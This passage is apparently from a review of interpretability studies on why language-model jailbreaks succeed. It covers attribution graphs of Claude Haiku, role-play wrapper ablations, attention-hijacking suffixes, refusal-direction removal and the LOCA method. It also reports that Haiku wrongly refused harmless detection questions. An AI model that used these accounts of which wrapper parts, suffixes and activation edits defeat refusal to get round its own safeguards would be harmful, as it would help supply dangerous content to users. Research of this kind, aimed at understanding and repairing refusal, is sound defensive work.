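Their separate study of refusals gives limited evidence about the role of training. Features for particular kinds of harm, which are active mostly on ordinary text, feed into general features for harmful requests, which are active mostly in chats. When the researchers trained a set of features only on pretraining data, very few were for refusal. They suggest that Haiku learned the categories of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning then connected them to refusal. If so, it makes sense that refusal depended on making the weapon rather than on the weapon as a topic,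 since people have harmless reasons to ask about weapons. But nobody traced these connections to particular training examples.

### Why it refused only after a sentence

By the time the model had restated the request, its features for making the weapon were roughly 80% as active as on the plain request, but the probability of a refusal was still only about 5%. After one more word, about 30% of completions avoided giving the instructions. Once the model had named a first ingredient, it almost always kept listing ingredients until the sentence or clause ended, mostly with probabilities above 99%.

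This partly supports the claim in the forum post on inner misalignment that ignorance cannot explain jailbreaks. Ignorance explains the first few words of this answer quite well, because the relevant features were inactive, but the model continued after they became active.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes the delay partly to a tension between grammatical coherence and safety. This resembles the tendency to continue whatever has begun, which Lyu and colleagues blame for jailbreaks in general. The trace also suggests that both failure modes proposed by Wei and colleagues can occur in one answer. The hidden word did not trigger the refusal features at the start, as in mismatched generalization, and then fluency conflicted with safety until the end of the sentence, as in competing objectives.

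The refusal itself came at the start of the next sentence. In the graph, features for harmful requests combined with features for a new sentence to promote a contrasting word such as "However". Lindsey and colleagues then set the new-sentence features to zero, and the result depended on how they treated attention:

| New-sentence features set to zero | Most likely next word | What the model did |
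|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns fixed | Opening of a direct refusal (81%) | Refused more bluntly |
| Attention patterns free to change | Continuation of the instructions (98%) | Kept complying |

The experiment holds attention fixed, so it tests only the paths in the graph. Through those paths, the new-sentence features affect how the model words its refusal, but whether it refuses at all depends on their effect on attention. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs omit the key mechanism.

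The researchers also tried a version of the prompt that discouraged sentence breaks, which made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. They show only one such exchange, but it is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the replacement model being accurate.

### A refusal with a different cause

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary results for a similar prompt that disguised the same word less thoroughly and failed. The researchers had planned to compare it with the successful jailbreak, and expected it to fall somewhere between that jailbreak and the plain request. But the failed prompt's graph contained no features specifically for making the weapon, and the word "make" contributed little to the refusal.

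If the graph was right, changing the request from making the weapon to detecting one should not have changed the response. When the researchers made that change, Haiku still refused, replying as though the user had asked how to make the weapon. It also refused when they asked a plain, harmless question about detection with only the one word disguised, but it answered when they wrote that word normally.

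Tracing was useful here because the graph led the researchers to a simple experiment on prompts, which showed that the model was refusing harmless requests as well. Someone who tested only harmful requests would have had no reason to doubt that the failed jailbreak was a success for safety training.

They still could not find the root cause. When they worked backwards from the features for harmful requests, they mostly reached error terms. They speculate that the disguise resembles jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence, such as a feature for disguised text.

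A feature's label can also be unreliable if it is based on too narrow a range of texts. Some features appeared to be about making the weapon, judging by the public texts used to illustrate them. But when the researchers wrote more varied prompts, one of these features also responded to usernames, slang and an emoji.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. This rough estimate covers all kinds of prompts. The figure for jailbreaks could well be lower, because jailbreaks often use strange text, which a replacement model trained on ordinary text is likely to reconstruct badly. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a garbled request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers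 could not trace the refusal back to the prompt.

Fixed attention is a problem even with ordinary text. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph links the answer to the "B" in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct, because the model did so through attention, which the graph doesn't explain. Ameisen and colleagues say that this makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

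A third gap is that the graphs show only active features. This matters especially for jailbreaks, which often work because a feature fails to become active. Lindsey and colleagues found the missing features for making the weapon by comparing the jailbreak with the plain request. This method works when there is a closely matched prompt that the model refuses. But a refusal that looks like a good comparison may have a different cause, as it did with the thinly disguised prompt.

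The method also takes a lot of labour. Lindsey and colleagues say that when it works, the overall picture in a graph is usually clear within one to two hours, and that checking it can take longer. Each graph explains a single token, so they needed several for this one jailbreak. At that rate, analysing just one graph for each of the 5,000 prompts in Pan and colleagues' dataset would take 5,000 to 10,000 hours, or two and a half to five years for someone working 2,000 hours a year. Most of those graphs might explain little.

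The prompts were also short, and Haiku answered this one without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic writes in its summary that both the method and the ways of interpreting its results must improve before researchers can trace the thousands of words of reasoning that newer models produce. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a "very significant likelihood" that a safety audit using the method would miss the computation that matters, so finding nothing wrong in a set of graphs is weak evidence that a model is safe.

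### Traces by other researchers

Outsiders cannot repeat the Haiku study because they have no access to the model's weights. But Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the tracing tools for popular open-weight models, with an interactive display on the website Neuronpedia.

*Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* describes an early attempt by Zenity Labs, an AI agent security group, to trace these attacks inside a model. One test used a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the model is supposed to read, to ask Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, about a politically sensitive event. Qwen refused the question when it was asked plainly but partly answered it when it was injected. Tripling the activity of features labelled "regret" made the model refuse outright. Doubling the activity of five features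 tied to an instruction about how to open the answer made it comply fully.

The second result is more informative about the cause. The regret features are active just before the answer, so changing them is close to changing the answer directly. The other five features respond to a specific part of the prompt, and they are consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that controlling the opening words of a model's response can weaken refusal.

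Zenity Labs also traced a successful jailbreak of Gemma2-2B, in which the model wrote a phishing email. Features for cyber security and illegal activity were active even though the model complied. The group suggests monitoring for such features but has not measured how often they are active in harmless conversations. It also reports that some graphs split into one set of features close to the prompt and another close to the output, with no clear connection between them. Those graphs contain no causal chain from the prompt to the answer, and the group suspects that error terms are partly responsible.

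Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic attempt in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. They used Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023, and compared graphs for 30 pairs of prompts, each with one harmless prompt and one attack. Four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Success correlated at 0.46 with "path rerouting", a measure of how much the strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph changed under attack. Wagle and colleagues say that this is the only one of their four measures whose confidence interval excludes zero, but in their table the intervals for two others also exclude it. With only four successes, one or two unusual prompts could produce most of the correlation.

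Wagle and colleagues' choice of comparison is a bigger weakness. They compared each attack with a harmless request, often on another subject, so the paths might have changed simply because the text was different. In one pair, the harmless prompt is about photosynthesis and the attack contains no specific harmful request. Lindsey and colleagues instead compared their jailbreak with a plain version of the same harmful request.

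They also tried to stop the four successful attacks by switching off the top three features in each, but this failed every time. They conclude that the attacks work through distributed pathways rather than individual features. That may be right, but switching off the features would also have failed if the graphs had picked out the wrong ones.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group and label features with less human work. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole description of a graph, and reports finding groups of features responsible for a jailbreak that draws harmful advice from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers could steer the model by changing these groups, which is better evidence of the groups' role than a plausible label. But this is another small model, and faster labelling still leaves the error terms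 and attention patterns unexplained.

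## Failing components: role-play jailbreaks of open-weight models

Attribution graphs take hours of work for each token they explain. A faster approach is to test larger parts of the network as possible causes, using hundreds of requests at once, which anyone can do with an open-weight model. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) used this approach to study jailbreaks that place a harmful request in an invented professional setting. The request is still stated openly, so they asked whether the model fails to recognize the harm or recognizes it and answers anyway.

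### Finding and removing a direction

One of their two main tools is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Researchers usually find such a direction by a difference of means. They run the model on harmful and harmless requests, record the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract:

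r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Averaging cancels much of what varies from one request to the next. But if the harmful requests are longer than the harmless ones or about different topics, r will also reflect these differences. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, with the same topic and form.

To remove the direction, they scale r to length 1, call the result r̂, and subtract from each activation h the part that lies along it:

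h′ = h − ⟨h, r̂⟩ r̂

Here ⟨h, r̂⟩ measures how far h extends along r̂. If an activation had only two numbers, with h = (3, 4) and r̂ = (0, 1), removing the component along r̂ would leave (3, 0). If the model stops refusing after this removal, the direction was contributing to refusal. Adding r instead should make the model refuse more. A single direction may be too simple an explanation, since Chowdhury and colleagues cite later work that found several independent ones.

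### Scoring a patch

The other tool is activation patching, which copies a component's activations from one run into another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score measures how strongly the model favours opening with a refusal, and that the model refuses whenever the score is above zero. The plain request scores +4 and the jailbreak scores −2, a gap of 6. Copying one component's activations from the plain run into the jailbreak run raises the score from −2 to +1, which closes half the gap and makes the model refuse.

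If an investigator copies the same component the other way, from the jailbreak into the plain run, the score might fall from +4 to +1. The effect is again half the gap, but the model still refuses. An investigator who only counts refusals would conclude that the component explains the whole jailbreak in one direction and none of it in the other. Chowdhury and colleagues count answers, so their results could contain this asymmetry.

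### Harm recognized at the request but not at the answer

The experiments used four fairly small models from 2024 and 2025: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. The harmful requests came from two standard collections, 520 from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench. Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the requests, depending on the model and collection. With a wrapper, they refused between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over four wrappers. For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts had a short system message that the wrapped ones lacked, which may account for part of the drop. Gemma had no system message in either case.

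Chowdhury and colleagues then measured the difference between harmful and harmless requests in two places. One was the text of the request. The other was the answer start, a few formatting tokens that the model reads just before it writes. If r is the difference for plain prompts and δ is the difference for wrapped ones, the score is

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A score near 1 means the difference is about as strong as before along its original direction, and a score near 0 means almost none of it remains in that direction.

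When a wrapper overcame a refusal, the late-layer scores on AdvBench were 0.75–0.80 at the request but only 0.09–0.14 at the answer start. When the model still refused, the score at the answer start was 0.26–0.30. These ranges cover three models and exclude Qwen3, which never refused a wrapped request. The pattern on HarmBench was similar. Chowdhury and colleagues use the term "safety relay" for the proposed link between the two positions. On their account, the model detects the harm, but this information has less influence by the time the model begins to answer.

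The high score at the request is less informative than it looks, because these models process text from left to right and activations at the request cannot depend on anything after it. The wrappers put their task and rules after the request, so those instructions could not have lowered the score there, however much they weakened refusal. The comparison between successful and failed jailbreaks is fairer because it uses the same position in both. But some groups of failed jailbreaks are tiny, as Gemma still refused 0, 6, 7 and 54 of the eligible AdvBench requests under the four wrappers. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the relay result as a pattern rather than an identified mechanism.

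They also intervened on the activations at the answer start. Adding back the missing part of the difference, r − δ, restored refusal in up to 100% of cases where a wrapper had overcome it. Removing the difference from plain prompts stopped the model from refusing in up to 96.8% of cases. These are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, and the researchers tested the directions on the same requests they had used to compute them. Some strengths reversed the direction rather than just removing it. The experiments show that activations at the answer start can control refusal, but they don't show how reliably the repair would work on new requests.

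### Which part of the wrapper matters

The wrappers have three parts: a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. In a separate experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues tested every combination of these parts. The table gives averages over three of the models, both collections and all four wrappers.

| Parts included | Harmful answers, % | Refusals, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 |
| Persona | 17.7 | 73.3 |
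| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 |
| Closing instructions | 26.4 | 64.6 |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9 | 40.3 |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8 | 23.7 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 |

The scenario alone adds 5.4 points to the rate of harmful answers and the closing instructions alone add 12.5, but together they add 51.9. An investigator who tested each part alone would find three weak causes and miss most of the effect. But removing the persona from the full wrapper lowers the rate by 14.4 points, removing the scenario lowers it by 29.3, and removing the closing instructions lowers it by 29.7. The persona matters least by this measure, whereas the researcher who tried JailbreakLens found that it mattered most in one strong template. The wording of particular templates may explain the difference.

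This experiment changed one part at a time and kept everything else fixed, so it avoids the problem of hidden common causes in Causal Analyst. But it covers only four wrappers, and each part is a block of text that might work for several reasons.

Next, Chowdhury and colleagues tried to cancel the effect of each part of the prompt inside the model. They computed the average activations at the start of the answer, once with that part and once without it, then shifted the activations towards the average without it, leaving the prompt unchanged. In prompts without a persona, cancelling the scenario lowered the rate of harmful answers by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. Cancelling the closing instructions lowered it by 11 to 35 points.

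The same method worked much less well on the full wrapper, which is the most effective jailbreak of the eight combinations. Whichever part the researchers cancelled, no model's rate except Gemma's fell by more than about 14 points, and Qwen3's rose slightly every time. The method can therefore explain only a limited part of the full wrapper's effect.

The shifts also made the models refuse harmless requests. Cancelling the scenario raised the refusal rate for these requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Under one wrapper, Gemma went from refusing 1.6% of them to refusing all or nearly all. Its responses still became more useful, because many of the refusals offered safe help, whereas 82% of the original responses were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

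### Three attention heads in Llama

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each drawing on earlier tokens in its own pattern. Chowdhury and colleagues screened these heads, and the neuron layers that follow them, in Llama-3.1-8B, using one wrapper without its persona. They then tested the most influential components on 258 requests. The table shows how patching changed the rate of harmful answers, in percentage points.

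| Component | Part of the wrapper tested | Copied from a run without that part | Copied from a run with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads in layer 15 | Scenario | −56.2 | +20.5 |
| Three heads in layer 12 | Closing instructions | −29.5 | +1.2 |
| Neurons in layer 10 | Closing instructions | −33.3 | +10.9 |

The first result is large, and random groups of heads from the same layers did not reproduce it. At least 145 of the automatic judge's 516 labels would have to be wrong to erase it, whereas three wrong labels would erase the effect of 1.2 points. However, 230 of the 258 requests had already appeared in earlier analyses that could have influenced where the researchers looked.

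The wrapper without its persona is also a strange starting point, because it disrupts many of Llama's answers even to harmless requests. The judge rated only 14.3% of these answers as useful and 57.4% as disrupted. It also rated 31.4% as harmful. Some of the harmful answers that patching prevented may therefore have come from the wrapper's scenario rather than from the request.

Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the heads in layer 15 distinguish carrying out a scenario from analysing it. When they copied the heads' outputs from prompts that asked the model to carry out a scenario into prompts that asked it to analyse one, the rate of harmful answers fell by 43.8 to 59.4 points. But the rate also changed when they copied outputs between two differently worded instructions to analyse, so the heads may be responding to the wording.

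Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for a chain of components. On 32 requests, patching the neurons in layer 10 prevented harmful answers in a net 13 cases, patching the heads in layer 12 prevented 11, and patching both prevented 17. If the neurons acted through the heads, holding the heads at their jailbreak values should have weakened the effect of patching the neurons, but it made no difference. They say these tests show that the components influence the answers but do not reveal a pathway. They also do not claim that these components cause the weak signal at the answer start, so the study has not found the component that disrupts the relay.

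### Other jailbreaks, other failures

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) examined seven kinds of attack on five Llama and Vicuna models. The researchers trained probes to tell harmful prompts from safe ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt. In the early layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. They continued to classify some as safe up to the last layer, but classified others as harmful by then.

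He and colleagues looked for the components responsible by calculating how much each one directly raised the probability of a refusal word compared with an affirmative word. In Llama-2-7B, a head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal and one in layer 26 most to agreement. Across the five models, jailbreaks that shifted such heads more also got safer scores from the probe, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. These correlations are weaker evidence than patching. The calculation also favours late components, which write almost directly to the output, over earlier ones that act through them.

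They conclude that every attack suppresses refusal components and strengthens affirmative ones, but their measurements contradict this. In Llama-2-7B, optimized suffixes left the refusal head at 0.9997 of its normal activity on harmful requests, while the affirmative head rose from about zero to 0.98. Another attack lowered the refusal head to 0.76 and left the affirmative head near zero. The two attacks seem to work differently in the same model.

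Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, explain in more detail how optimized suffixes work. These are strings of apparently meaningless text that an algorithm finds by trial and error. The researchers measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to what an attention layer delivers to the last token before the answer. If Y is the layer's total output there and Y(T) is the portion that comes from some part T of the prompt, then

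share of T = ⟨Y(T), Y⟩ / ‖Y‖²

The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. In Gemma-2-2B, optimized suffixes had shares at least 1.5 times as large as those of other kinds of suffix, including a hand-written jailbreak. In one example, the request's share almost disappeared in the later layers.

They tested this on 1,000 successful jailbreaks by blocking attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens just before the answer, and nearly all of the jailbreaks then failed. Blocking this attention also removed much of the effect of most suffixes when the researchers had already started the answer with an agreeable phrase. The suffix must therefore do more than produce the right opening words, although Qi and colleagues' work suggests that those words matter a great deal.

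Ben-Tov and colleagues also copied the attention outputs at those formatting tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, which made most of the failed attacks succeed. So these outputs are usually both necessary and sufficient for this kind of jailbreak. But this copies everything that attention brought to those tokens, including information from the request, so the second test does not isolate the suffix's contribution.

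A third account describes a conflict between continuing text and refusing. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text, which Lyu and colleagues blame for jailbreaks more generally. Deng's team used patching to pick out candidate heads and then switched each one off. They called a head a safety head if switching it off made harmful answers more common, and a continuation head if it made them less common.

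Scaling the heads' outputs up had the opposite effects. In Llama-2-7B, the jailbreak originally worked on 16.0% of AdvBench requests. Multiplying the outputs of three safety heads by five lowered this to 4.4%, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. The formula Deng and colleagues give for the initial search seems to be wrong, because with the copying they describe, it would give the highest score to a head that has no effect. The scaling results don't depend on that formula, but a head at five times its normal strength may have effects it never has at normal strength.

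The most useful result from Deng and colleagues is that the same experiment picked out safety heads that help recognize harm in Llama-2 but control refusal in Qwen2.5-7B. They asked the models to judge whether requests were harmful, using a format in which a habitual refusal would count as the wrong answer. Switching off Llama-2's safety heads lowered its detection of harmful requests from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching them off changed nothing, but multiplying them by five lowered detection from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused instead of judging. Someone who repaired the Llama heads and expected the same repair to work in Qwen would be strengthening the wrong ability. Deng and colleagues did not test role-play jailbreaks, so their account may not apply to those attacks.

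### Tokens, neurons, layers and representations

The causality framework of Zhao and colleagues, whose experiment with replacing single tokens came up earlier, also covers interventions inside the model. For any suspected component x and outcome y, it defines the average causal effect as

ACE = E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

where E is the average and "do" means that the investigator sets the component directly instead of observing it. Zhao and colleagues applied this idea at four levels in Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The ranges in the table cover all three models.

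| Level | Starting prompts | Intervention | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Successful jailbreaks | Replace one token | 100% | 24–30% or 64–72%, depending on the attack |
| Neurons | Plain harmful requests | Switch off all neurons flagged as critical | 0% | 47–58% |
| Layers | Plain harmful requests | Remove a run of neighbouring layers | 0% | 91–93% |
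| Representations | Plain harmful requests | Shift activations towards those of harmless prompts | 0% | 93–96% |

These figures don't support a ranking of the levels. The token test measures whether a jailbreak can be stopped, while the other three measure whether one can be caused without a jailbreak prompt. The layer test counts a request as a success if removing any run of layers works, so each request gets many attempts. The shift of representations is also very large, at half the activation's length in every layer.

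A more basic problem is that the last three tests identify the parts a model needs in order to refuse, and a jailbreak may not affect those parts. For example, the refusal head that He and colleagues found was almost fully active when Llama-2-7B received an optimized suffix. Damaging that head might well stop the model from refusing plain requests, but this would not mean that the head explains why the suffix works.

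Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms are concentrated in layers 2 to 12, because removing early layers most often disabled refusal. But their other tests support this less clearly. In Llama-2-7B, shifting representations in layers 2 to 8 produced harmful answers to 66.8% of requests, and shifting them only in layers 22 to 28 still did so for 54.8%. Because this intervention works in nearly all layers, it is poor evidence about where the safety mechanisms are.

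Three of these studies examined Llama-2-7B, and they point to different layers. Zhao and colleagues emphasize layers 2 to 12, He and colleagues found their refusal head in layer 21, and Deng and colleagues found the strongest effects in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. Each method may be sensitive to a different part of a long process. That is more likely than early layers detecting harm and later ones turning the detection into a refusal, because Deng and colleagues' safety heads seem to help with detection, and the one they name is in layer 27.

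### Where the accounts agree

The studies agree most clearly that the last few tokens before the answer are important. Chowdhury and colleagues found a weak harm signal there, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found that optimized suffixes need to reach those tokens to work. Probes by He and colleagues, which read the last of those tokens, rated many jailbreaks as safe.

He et al. and Chowdhury et al. appear to disagree about whether a jailbroken model recognizes harm. He et al. write that jailbreaks deceive the model's perception of harmfulness, whereas Chowdhury et al. find that the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. But He et al. probed the last token of the prompt and the tokens of the answer, not the request itself, and Chowdhury et al. also found that little of the distinction remained by the end of the prompt. A jailbreak could therefore leave the harm signal intact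 at the request, and a probe at the last token could still classify the prompt as safe.

The accounts propose different mechanisms. A suffix that draws attention away from the request could weaken the signal before the answer, as could a scenario that changes the output of a few heads. In the jailbreak that Deng and colleagues studied, a strong tendency to continue might overcome a refusal signal still present. "The relay failed" describes what some of these failures have in common, but it doesn't identify which component to repair.

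### A cause or only a switch

When copying a component's output from another run restores refusal, the component passes a counterfactual test. This is good evidence that the three heads in layer 15 helped cause many of Llama's harmful answers under that one wrapper. Shifting activations along a direction is weaker evidence, because it also made Gemma refuse harmless requests.

The reverse patch tests whether the altered output is enough to produce the jailbreak. For the heads in layer 12, it hardly was: copying one way lowered the rate of harmful answers by 29.5 points, and copying the other way raised it by only 1.2. There are at least three possible explanations:

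- The heads' altered output may be one of several changes that the jailbreak needs together, like two suspicious phrases that work only as a pair.
- The patch may move the model equally far in both directions but cross the threshold for refusal in only one, as in the invented example.
- The heads may act as a general switch, so that the copied output makes the model refuse whatever caused the jailbreak.

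Counting answers cannot separate these explanations, but a continuous refusal score would show whether the effect was equal in both directions. An investigator could test for a general switch by applying the same patch to jailbreaks that leave those heads' outputs unchanged. If refusal returned there too, the heads would be a useful place to intervene but a poor explanation of the original failure. If it returned only for jailbreaks that had changed those outputs, that would be much better evidence that the change caused the failure.

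Even then, the heads would be an intermediate cause, because the wrapper changed their output and training made them sensitive to it. Patching is done on the finished model, so it can't identify the training examples responsible. The selected components are also specific to one model and one incomplete wrapper. A search for the smallest change that restores refusal on a single prompt is narrower, since it doesn't depend on the same components failing in every jailbreak.

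## Explaining a single jailbreak: the smallest change that restores refusal

The studies of failing components looked for what many jailbreaks have in common, but someone investigating an actual incident has one prompt and one harmful answer, and wants to know what went wrong in that case. In May 2026, Shubham Kumar and Narendra Ahuja of the University of Illinois proposed a method for this, LOCA (from "local" and "causal"), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. LOCA takes a jailbreak that worked and searches for a few changes to the model's activations that make the model refuse.

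### What an average can hide

The usual alternative is to average over many jailbreaks. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, ran four chat models on 352 harmful requests, with and without 25 kinds of jailbreak. For each kind that worked well, they computed a vector as the difference between the mean activations on the jailbroken and plain versions of the requests, much as the refusal direction is computed. They then subtracted each vector from the activations during jailbreaks that had all succeeded. Whichever vector they used, the average success rate fell from 100% to below 14%, even though most of these jailbreaks were of different kinds from the one used to compute the vector. They suggest that different jailbreaks may work through a similar mechanism, whereas Kirch and colleagues concluded the opposite because their probes transferred badly between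 attacks.

Disruption probably explains part of the drop, since a random vector of the same length also lowered the success rate, to between 57% and 71%. A bigger problem with the inference is that the models usually refuse the plain requests and comply with the jailbreaks, so each of these vectors contains the difference between refusing and complying. Subtracting that difference could restore refusal even if each kind of jailbreak had broken it in a different way.

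An average can also describe a mechanism that no jailbreak uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five jailbreaks only lower a harm signal by 4, and five others only raise a fiction signal by 4. On average, a jailbreak lowers the harm signal by 2 and raises the fiction signal by 2, but none of the ten changes both signals.

Real jailbreaks do seem to differ in this way. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction that tracks whether a model treats a request as harmful and another that tracks whether it is about to refuse. They used the first to test successful jailbreaks. In Llama-2-7B, it flagged every jailbreak that used an optimized suffix or a template, so the model complied despite treating the request as harmful. But it flagged only 41.6% of those that relied on persuasion. In Qwen2-7B, it flagged more of the persuasion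 jailbreaks (75.0%) than the template ones (53.5%). The right explanation therefore depends on the strategy and the model, and it can differ between prompts even when both are the same.

Kumar and Ahuja add that the same strategy may work for one kind of harm, such as violence, and fail for another, such as cyberattacks. They give this as a reason to study single cases but don't test it. The best support comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who found that the harmfulness direction varies much more between risk categories than the refusal direction does. A wrapper might therefore hide one kind of harm from the model but not another.

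### How LOCA searches

LOCA starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version of the same request that it answers. It then patches small parts of the activations from the run on the original request into the run on the jailbroken version.

The parts come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds a layer's activations from labelled features like those in the Haiku study. Each feature has its own direction, and a candidate change moves the activation at one token along one feature's direction, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

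Patching requires a counterpart in the plain request for each jailbreak token, but the jailbreak is usually much longer. LOCA therefore repeats the request's tokens until the lengths match. If the request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 200, each request token becomes the counterpart of 20 jailbreak tokens. The formatting tokens before the answer are identical in both prompts, so LOCA pairs them directly.

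To find out how far the jailbreak run is from a refusal, LOCA compares the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer in the two runs, using KL divergence. It then estimates how much each candidate change would reduce that gap:

d(i, v) = [∇KL · v] × [(h°ᵢ − hᵢ) · v]

Here hᵢ is the jailbreak's activation at token i, h°ᵢ is its counterpart from the plain request, and v is the feature's direction. The first bracket is the slope, which is how fast the gap grows as the activation moves along v. The second is how far the two runs differ along v. If the slope is −0.3 and the difference is 2, the estimated change in the gap is −0.6. A feature with a steeper slope of −0.5 but a difference of 0.4 gives −0.2, so LOCA would rank the first feature higher. A feature scores zero if the two runs don't differ along v, even if it could push the model strongly towards refusal.

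LOCA makes the change with the most negative score:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + [(h°ᵢ − hᵢ) · v] v

It then recalculates all the scores and picks again, because the first change may have altered the value of the others. In the experiments, it made up to 20 changes. Kumar and Ahuja count refusal as restored once the model's most likely first token is the one that began its refusal of the plain request.

The estimate saves a lot of computation because there are so many possible changes. In the paper's worked example, the prompt has about 670 tokens and the list has at least 125,000 features, which makes roughly 80 million single changes and about 3,000 trillion pairs. When Kumar and Ahuja compared the estimates with the real effects of 28,000 changes in Llama, the correlation was 0.81, with the largest errors in the earliest layer they tested.

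### How many changes it takes

Kumar and Ahuja took their jailbreaks from the dataset by Kirch and colleagues. They set aside a fifth of it for testing and kept the pairs in which the plain request failed and the jailbreak succeeded. They acknowledge that this makes the sample uneven. Kirch and colleagues report that the median method worked 4% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and the best one 40%, so a few methods probably supply many of the pairs.

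| Model | Eligible pairs | Where refusal returned | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 225 | Early layers | 6–8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 438 | Layer 36 onwards | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 222 | Layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 334 | Around layer 10 | 12 |

By layer 7 of Llama, LOCA restored refusal in every pair tested. The number of pairs is unclear because the text implies 225 for Llama and gives 140 for Gemma-3, but the main figure's caption lists 50.

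The two earlier methods in the comparison often failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. One is from *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025), which calculates which early features most affect the refusal direction. The other is from *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025). Both methods average or sum their slopes over all the tokens and choose all their features at once, while LOCA looks at single tokens and recalculates after each change. Kumar and Ahuja removed these two differences from LOCA one at a time on Gemma-2, and it did worse each time, which is good evidence that both help.

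The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the older methods. Neither was designed to explain a given jailbreak, so Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them. The main measures also cover only the first token, which is what LOCA optimizes. Kumar and Ahuja also generated full answers for 50 Llama jailbreaks and had an automatic judge assess them, and LOCA again did best at every layer. But they generated those answers after making all 20 changes, so the claim that about six changes are enough still depends on the first token alone.

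That token is not always a reliable sign of refusal. In 10.0% of the eligible Llama pairs and 5.5% of the Gemma-2 pairs, the refusal and the harmful answer began with the same word. One model opened with a refusal and then complied. Another began its harmful answer with the Roman numeral I, which looks the same as the first word of "I cannot". LOCA has almost nothing to correct in such cases, but the measure still counts them as refusals. Kumar and Ahuja say the problem is mostly confined to a few attack methods, so an investigator can anticipate it, and they suggest comparing the first several tokens instead.

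LOCA took about seven seconds to choose 20 changes, whereas an attribution graph takes hours to read and check. But a person still has to read the labels on LOCA's features, and Kumar and Ahuja found this slow and error-prone in Llama's early layers.

### One jailbreak from start to finish

Kumar and Ahuja's worked example is a jailbreak that got Llama-3.1-8B to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. AutoDAN, an automated method, produced the wrapper, which describes the model as running in a privileged developer mode. They ran LOCA on this jailbreak twice, once in a middle layer and once in an early layer. The last column shows the gap remaining after each change.

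| Layer | Token changed | Texts on which the feature is active | Change | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Marker for the assistant's turn | Harmful chat requests | +1.50 | 0.77 |
| 11 | A punctuation mark in the prompt | Requests to write code | −1.48 | 0.04 |
| 3 | Part of a word telling the model to make up missing facts | Generic text, no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| 3 | Marker for the assistant's turn | Newsletters, cookies and logins | −0.39 | 2.71 |
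| 3 | The same punctuation mark as above | Descriptions of chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3 | A full stop | Descriptions of chemical companies | −1.20 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Marker for the end of the user's turn | Harmless chat questions | +0.70 | 0.40 |

Two changes in layer 11 were enough to restore refusal. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a feature for harmful requests, and that the talk of a developer mode made the request look like a harmless one about code. The second conclusion is more informative because it links the failure to something specific to this wrapper. The first adds little beyond the fact that the model failed to register a harmful request just before answering.

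The five changes in layer 3 are much harder to interpret. Kumar and Ahuja read the first as a sign that the model treated making things up as harmless, but the feature has no clear pattern, so their interpretation is close to a guess. The last change strengthened a feature labeled as representing harmless questions, and the model then refused, the opposite of what the label suggests. They think they probably misunderstood that feature.

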